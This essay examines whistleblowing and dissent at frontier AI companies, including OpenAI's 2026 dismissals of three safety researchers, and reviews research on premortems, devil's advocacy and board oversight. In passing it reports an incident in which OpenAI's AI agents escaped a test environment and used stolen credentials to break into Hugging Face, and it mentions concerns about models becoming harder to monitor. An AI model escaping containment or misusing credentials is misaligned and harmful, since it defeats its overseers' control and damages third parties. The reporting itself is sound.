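In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them about AI was legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after every other route had failed.

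OpenAI says it had opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, and in October it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 later required a channel much like the one the letter requested, but without the independent organization. The letter's request about going public has made the least progress. European law grants it in limited circumstances, but American law mostly doesn't.

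Even after OpenAI changed its exit agreements, doubts remained about what people could say while they still worked there. In August, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on researchers trying to publish work about the risks of advanced AI, and told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had already left, so he presumably heard some of this secondhand.

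In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing the sensitive parts. Mowshowitz discusses his account of the firing at length in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had earlier annoyed management by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that raising those concerns didn't lead to his departure.

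### What companies promise their employees

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers in late 2025. Of the companies whose answers are known, only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy. xAI and Anthropic said they had private ones, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic told the institute that it planned to share more soon (*Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025), and it published a policy in December. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published one in January. AIWI's *AI Companies* found no company that publishes the outcomes of the reports it receives.

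Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct under private policies. Outside research partners also seem able to use the published policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two more channels, an alert system for emergencies and a forum where employees can suggest safety improvements. A researcher who thinks the rules are too weak would naturally use the forum, but it only takes suggestions.

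OpenAI's policy is much broader and grew from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. It divides complaints into misconduct and safety concerns. If someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

Safety concerns get a different process, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business decision and has already had proper attention. Otherwise, they can pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release.

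This process could prevent OpenAI from ignoring a warning, but it gives an employee little help if the company overrules her. That's defensible, because a company can't reopen every decision that one researcher dislikes, and the policy says that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But the policy describes no way to appeal to the safety committee, which can stop a release, so the compliance team may decide whether the committee ever hears about the concern.

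AIWI reviewed the policy and thought OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It found no explicit commitment to several things that SB 53 requires, including the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may do them anyway. AIWI also warned that promises in a company policy may not be legally enforceable, and advised anyone with a serious concern to see a lawyer before using the internal channel.

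In support, AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier, because most people tell their boss before they tell the government. If 95% of all whistleblowers report internally first, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean that reporting internally is slightly safer.

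### Do reporting systems work?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) compares how heavily employees used their companies' internal reporting systems with the lawsuits and fines that followed. It uses data that researchers rarely see: well over a million reports from around a thousand listed American companies, provided by NAVEX, the largest provider of corporate hotlines.

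Companies where the number of reports was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. One explanation is that managers learn about problems while they are still cheap to fix.

The study can't establish that the hotlines caused the difference, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits. But companies with more wrongdoing should get more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the hotlines' benefit. Many of the reports are also about harassment or unfair treatment. An investigator can usually find out whether a manager harassed someone, but would find it harder to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

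The result suggests how directors should read the quarterly reports under SB 53. NAVEX's customers typically get around 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would expect about 75 reports of all kinds a year. If its directors hear of only two, they should probably worry that people don't trust the channel. Anthropic uses NAVEX for its anonymous reports, so it could easily make that comparison.

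*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

That figure rests on a few dozen people at most, and they weren't typical, because a complaint that a manager fixed within a week would never have entered the data. Most of the cases also predate Sarbanes-Oxley's protections or came soon after them. Still, these people had correctly reported frauds big enough to make the news, and that apparently did little to help their careers.

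Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases in health care, where whistleblowers can collect part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. Nobody offers a reward for showing that a lawful product is unsafe or that a lawful contract is unaffordable.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the company's worst known safety failure. In that incident, which OpenAI revealed in July, a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack.

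OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each had broken the rules more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

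Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation. He said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no examples and put nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

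Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. According to the letter the three published on October 8, he coordinated the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

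Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had permission to access the executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source for a September 1 article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

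They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council, and asked OpenAI to do the following:

1. Keep its promise to put outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR.
2. Keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, and not go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder while safety depends on it.
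3. Let safety researchers talk openly with one another and with outside experts, and set out clear rules for doing so.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. It also gave NPR a memo from an unnamed research leader, who wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

Outsiders still don't know which rules the three allegedly broke, when, or what information was involved. They also don't know who ran the investigation, whether the investigators asked the managers and directors who had allegedly supported Balesni's work, or whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. OpenAI may have decent reasons for silence, since the details might be sensitive and publishing accusations against former employees risks a lawsuit, but the three can't rebut charges they haven't seen. None of the three oversight groups is known to have answered publicly.

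It's odd that one investigation led to such different explanations. This is a guess, but OpenAI may have searched the messages of people who dealt with outsiders to find the source of the September article. It might then have found real but unrelated violations, because people with a lot of outside contact have more chances to break a rule about it. If so, OpenAI could be honest about its stated reason, and other researchers could still learn from the dismissals to avoid outside experts.

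OpenAI's policy wouldn't have helped Korbak or Balesni much. It lets employees report to outside authorities, such as regulators, police and Congress, without asking first, but METR, a private nonprofit, isn't one. The same policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Whether talking to METR is part of the job or a firing offense depends on what someone at OpenAI has authorized. According to the letter, the company was still writing the rules during the investigation.

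SB 53 might help the employees OpenAI dismissed if they had raised a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act with a manager. They would first have to show that raising it probably contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and would have to reveal in court what it has so far kept private.

Wang wrote that they were not the first people pushed out of OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Aschenbrenner's account of 2024 closely resembles Balesni's, and both describe removing sensitive details before sharing material. Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed the erotic chats, also denies OpenAI's reason for dismissing her. In every case OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to dissent, which neither outsiders nor an employee deciding whether to speak up can check.

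### What became of the three requests

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its safety work from inside the company. The three researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissals to drop METR, so that fear has not come true. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

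Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but the program gives them less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

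The rules for conversations with assessors matter most to an employee with a warning. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Assessors can also ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. These are the clear rules that the letter requested, at least for Apollo, but under them an employee can't safely tell an assessor something in confidence.

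OpenAI has so far responded to the second request mostly with statements of agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse. The agreement will be tested when OpenAI has a model that performs better but is harder to monitor.

### A protest that executives joined

A few months before the dismissals, many OpenAI employees openly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement about slowing the whole industry. According to the three fired researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, and Wang coined the term "pacing".

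Nobody seems to have suffered for signing. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, commented under his own name that the world was in "a deadly race" and that no company was willing to stop by itself.

OpenAI does tolerate strong public statements about AI risk, which counts against the idea that it fires people simply for voicing concern. But the statement criticized competition in general, and no executive had to change a plan because of it. Signing is also much safer when your boss has signed, because an employee who writes that the industry should be able to slow down is then agreeing with her employer, which she wouldn't be if she asked it to cancel next month's release.

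The comparison is limited because the statement revealed no confidential information, and OpenAI says that mishandling such information was the only reason for the dismissals. Separating the two explanations would require an example of an employee who kept their job after publicly opposing a particular OpenAI decision without revealing anything confidential.

### Staying or going

Some employees gave up on persuading their companies and resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. He also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, according to NPR, and lawmakers noticed his warning. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture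 "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

Coxon and Robinson left and publicly explained why, combining what Hirschman called exit and voice. Robinson also faced a lower financial cost than Kokotajlo, who expected in 2024 to give up his OpenAI shares to keep the right to criticize the company.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In a letter published the same day, the three dismissed researchers instead urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, which is hard to do from outside. Wang wanted employees to "take a stand".

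Much of the disagreement is about how often companies act on warnings. Suppose a safety team has ten members, and each has an independent 15% chance of noticing a particular dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If four leave, it falls to 62%. At a company that acts on nine warnings out of ten, the chance of fixing the flaw then drops from 72% to 56%, so the departures are dangerous. At a company that acts on one in ten, it drops only from 8% to 6%, and the four might easily do more good by warning the public than by staying.

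The example leaves out several reasons to stay. As Hirschman warned, the people who leave are likely to be the ones who cared most, and the company may replace them with people who object less. Outsiders also depend on insiders to tell them what is going on. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack partly because OpenAI had employees like Korbak who wanted the investigation to succeed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety, but judged current models low-risk. Someone with those beliefs can reasonably think the most useful place to work is a company building the next models.

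On the other hand, a safety researcher's work can make a reckless company look careful and its products better and easier to sell. She may also overestimate her influence, since she knows about every warning she gave but much less about why management acted as it did. Her shares give her another reason to conclude that she should stay. Even Amodei's argument that competition for recruits spreads good practices works only if some people are willing to leave or turn down companies that behave badly.

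An employee who can't tell whether her company listens could decide in advance what would make her leave. She might stay as long as the safety committee answers the warnings she brings it, and leave if the company fires a colleague for bringing one and won't explain why. After October, some of OpenAI's safety researchers probably have a similar condition in mind, and they don't yet know whether OpenAI has met it.

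## Which ways of organising disagreement improve decisions?

Employees have less need to choose between silence and resignation if their company makes disagreement a normal part of decision-making. The company can assign someone to argue against a plan, or ensure that people who already disagree can reach the board. Psychologists have mostly studied assigned critics, who are easy to arrange in a laboratory. Access to the board matters more to a finance chief, but there is less evidence for it.

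### Ordering someone to disagree

In *devil's advocacy*, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to propose an alternative. In *dialectical inquiry*, a subgroup starts from the opposite assumptions and builds a rival plan, and the two sides then debate which assumptions to keep. For the data-center contract, a devil's advocate would say that revenue might not triple. A subgroup using dialectical inquiry would assume that revenue only doubles and work out how much computing power the company should then lease.

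In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company case. Some groups used either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, and others talked until they reached a consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which matters a lot to executives who have to carry out a decision.

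Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the two conflict methods again did better than consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason and found that groups using either conflict method produced better work than the average of their members' individual efforts. Consensus groups showed no measurable improvement over that average.

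It's unclear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in a 1986 study, but in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better ones, though it also took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry did better and participants liked it best.

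Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Researchers in this field usually compare these methods with simply receiving an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk concluded in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve on the expert's recommendation alone. A board that hears one confident presentation from management is in much the same position as the people who received only that recommendation.

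De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis, however, found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. Teams in trouble probably argue more, so the disagreement may not be the cause. A larger meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) found that the link between task disagreement and performance was more favorable among top management teams.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

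The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that people know an assigned critic may not believe what she says. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Another person either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for it because the experimenter had told him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same prewritten arguments and differed only in whether they seemed to mean them. When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held.

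*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people proposed and how good they were. It compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, which varied in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

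These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic. If a finance chief sincerely thinks the contract is too big, the board should hear from her and not from a colleague assigned to argue her view. If everybody agrees, an assigned critic is still better than none, but hearing one shouldn't reassure the directors much. The drawback of sincere dissent is that the finance chief has to keep working for the man she opposed and can't say, as an assigned critic could, that she was only doing as she was told.

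### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem* lets people criticize a plan without opposing it. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone privately writes down reasons, and the group reads them out one at a time. In *The premortem*, Collins retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method. During a premortem on military planning software, a team member who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

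In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the quality of those reasons wasn't checked. Collins points out that Klein cited this experiment as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons. In a later experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. The premortem group's confidence also recovered the most after they thought of solutions, but nobody can say whether it ended up at the right level.

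The best test that Collins describes used 101 experienced program managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario based on a real project. Some teams ran a premortem and others brainstormed. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also identified more of the surprises that had occurred in that project.

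*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made participants less confident, but it also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. Executives who imagine a failed data center may likewise write "demand collapsed" when a more useful answer is "we signed for twice what we needed".

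All of these findings come from exercises, mostly with students or online volunteers. Some of the exercises included managers and engineers, which makes the results more believable, but their pay and reputation didn't depend on the plan they were criticizing.

### Getting a warning past the chief executive

A premortem is of little use to the board if the chief executive decides what the directors hear about it. In a private session, the audit committee questions the finance chief without the chief executive present. This takes perhaps half an hour. Suspicion is a bigger problem than the time, because a finance chief who *asks* to see the directors alone all but announces a dispute. The committee can avoid this by scheduling a private session at every meeting, whether or not the finance chief has anything to say.

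Two earlier cases suggest how much private sessions with directors could achieve. Donald Romans gave Trans Union's board a mild version of his doubts with his chief executive in the room, and might have been blunter alone. At HP, Cathie Lesjak was blunt in front of everyone, and the board still overruled her. Private sessions can keep a warning from being ignored, but the directors can still reject it.

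Independent directors can also meet without any executives. Nasdaq requires this of its listed companies, including "controlled" ones such as Meta. The best argument for these meetings comes from *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005), which surveyed outside directors. Directors of companies with poor results tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about strategy, so they kept quiet. This is evidence from real boards that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that meeting without executives solves it. Because every company on the exchange has to hold these meetings, few similar companies without them are available for comparison.

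A board can hire its own adviser when it doesn't trust management's figures. The audit committee of a listed company has a legal right to do so at the company's expense, and a private company's board can give itself the same power. A $2 million review of the data-center contract would add about 0.003% to a $60 billion bill. It is harder to find an adviser who has no other interest in the deal. When the ambulance company Rural/Metro was for sale, the investment bank advising its board also hoped to finance the buyer, and a Delaware court later ordered the bank to pay almost $76 million. Paying an adviser a fixed fee whether or not the company signs removes one of the adviser's reasons to approve.

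### Auditors who report to the board

*Internal audit* is a team within the company that checks how well the company manages risk and reports its findings to the board, usually through the audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places it third in a common three-part scheme. The people who build and sell products manage the risks first, risk specialists help and challenge them, and the auditors tell the board how far it can trust what both groups say. An auditor could compare the analyst's forty pages on the data-center contract with the paper the directors received and report that the pessimistic forecast was missing, but she wouldn't decide whether the contract was wise.

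Schuett also thinks auditors could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He cites studies of companies in other industries that link internal audit to better financial results and fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

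Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect audits of AI models to be expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. They expect audits of governance, such as who can override a safety committee, to be cheap, cause little delay and stay valid longer. Governance therefore seems the easier place to start, yet they found little evidence that outside checks on developers cover it.

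There is little public evidence that AI developers have set up internal audit functions. Schuett found none that seemed to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Magic, which develops AI for writing code, 0% on this point because its safety policy doesn't mention one, though a company could have internal auditors without saying so there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit function.

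Companies face some pressure to change. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, asks developers to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for telling the board or a similar independent body whether their risk management is adequate. For European purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is some distance from the people who decide what to release. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute recommended an independent audit at Google DeepMind, where it couldn't tell which internal body can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

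### Redesigning the approval of a compute contract

These arrangements can be combined. In the earlier example, a developer is about to sign a ten-year contract at $6 billion a year. If its revenue of $5 billion only doubles in two years instead of tripling, it will lose $4 billion a year and have $6 billion in cash to cover the losses. The board could require the following:

1. Everyone in finance who worked on the forecast takes part in a premortem and writes down reasons for failure. The new analyst doesn't have to volunteer her doubts, because everyone has to hand in a list.
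2. Four weeks before the vote, the finance chief sends her forecast and reasoning straight to every director. The chief executive gets a copy at the same time and can't edit it. All phases of a project count as one contract, so nobody can avoid the vote by splitting it up.
3. The chief executive answers in writing within a week. He has to say which of her assumptions he rejects, and how the company will pay if she is right.
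4. The audit committee questions the finance chief alone, with an adviser of its own if the two forecasts are far apart. The independent directors then meet without executives. The chief executive can't dismiss her without the committee's consent.
5. If the board approves the contract, the minutes record why it overruled her. For example: "The finance chief puts the chance of tripling at 50%. We put it at 75%, because three large customers have signed since her forecast."
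6. The board sets a revenue figure that will reopen the decision.

The directors read the finance chief's forecast before they hear the chief executive's presentation. See and colleagues thought this order might help but didn't test it.

At a steady growth rate, revenue on course to triple will be $8.7 billion (5 × √3) after one year, and revenue on course to double will be $7.1 billion (5 × √2). A revenue threshold of $8 billion separates the two cases fairly well. But reopening the decision is pointless if the company owes the full $60 billion regardless, so it has to negotiate a way out before it signs.

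Suppose the supplier charges $1 billion for the right to cancel half the capacity after the first year, and half is enough if revenue only doubles. Payments would then fall to $3 billion a year and the company would lose $1 billion a year instead of $4 billion, so its remaining $5 billion would last five years instead of fifteen months. Canceling saves $3 billion in the first year of lower payments, which alone makes the right worth buying if the chance of needing it is above one-third. It saves $30 billion over the whole contract, so a chance of about 3% would be enough. The supplier may well refuse, since it probably borrowed against the full contract, and the directors should know that before they vote.

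No company is known to have tested this whole procedure. It would at least establish whether directors had read a warning in the dissenter's own words, which nobody outside OpenAI can determine about Sarah Friar's reported warnings. It wouldn't restrain a founder willing to replace the directors.

### Objections

The most common complaint is delay. Schuett accepts that an internal audit might have held up GPT-4 for weeks or months. Delay is easier to avoid with a contract for a data center that opens in two years, because lawyers usually need weeks to draft it and the board can do its work in that time. If a supplier demands an answer by Friday, the directors can shorten every deadline and still insist on both documents.

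Written warnings can also leak. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe running premortems on American defense strategies. They worried that the results would leak and that opponents would quote them against a plan, so they worked quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. Keeping no record protects the plan but lets everyone forget the warning. A company could instead keep the premortem lists within the finance department and send the directors only the forecast and the reply. Executives who know that the board has read their objections also have less reason to take them to a newspaper, though some still will.

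People may also follow the procedure without reconsidering anything. The chief executive may reply with a page of boilerplate, and the directors may record that they "carefully considered" everything. The experiments on assigned critics and premortems give some reason to expect this. The board can check by comparing the first draft of each large contract with the version it signed. If the size, price and exit terms stayed the same for ten contracts in a row, the procedure is probably a formality.

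Miller and Rosenblum also feared that cautious participants would weaken a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. The procedure above gives the finance chief a hearing and an answer but no veto. It also records her forecasts, so if she predicts disaster every year and none arrives, the directors can give her less weight. The Future of Life Institute wants to give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group what amounts to a veto, by ending the power of the company's leaders to override it. The case for a veto is stronger on safety than on spending, because the people who would be harmed never agreed to take the risk. But whoever holds the veto will get the blame for a disaster and little credit for a useful product, so they will probably refuse too much.

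The hardest objection to answer is that executives will stop writing things down. Shareholders can often obtain board papers, and a chief executive who knows this may prefer to make his case by telephone. The board can refuse to vote until it has his written reply, so he would lose the contract if he didn't provide one. The directors also have reason to insist, because the record helps protect them legally if they reject the finance chief's advice. But no rule can stop him from telling the finance chief, before she has written anything, what he hopes she will forecast.
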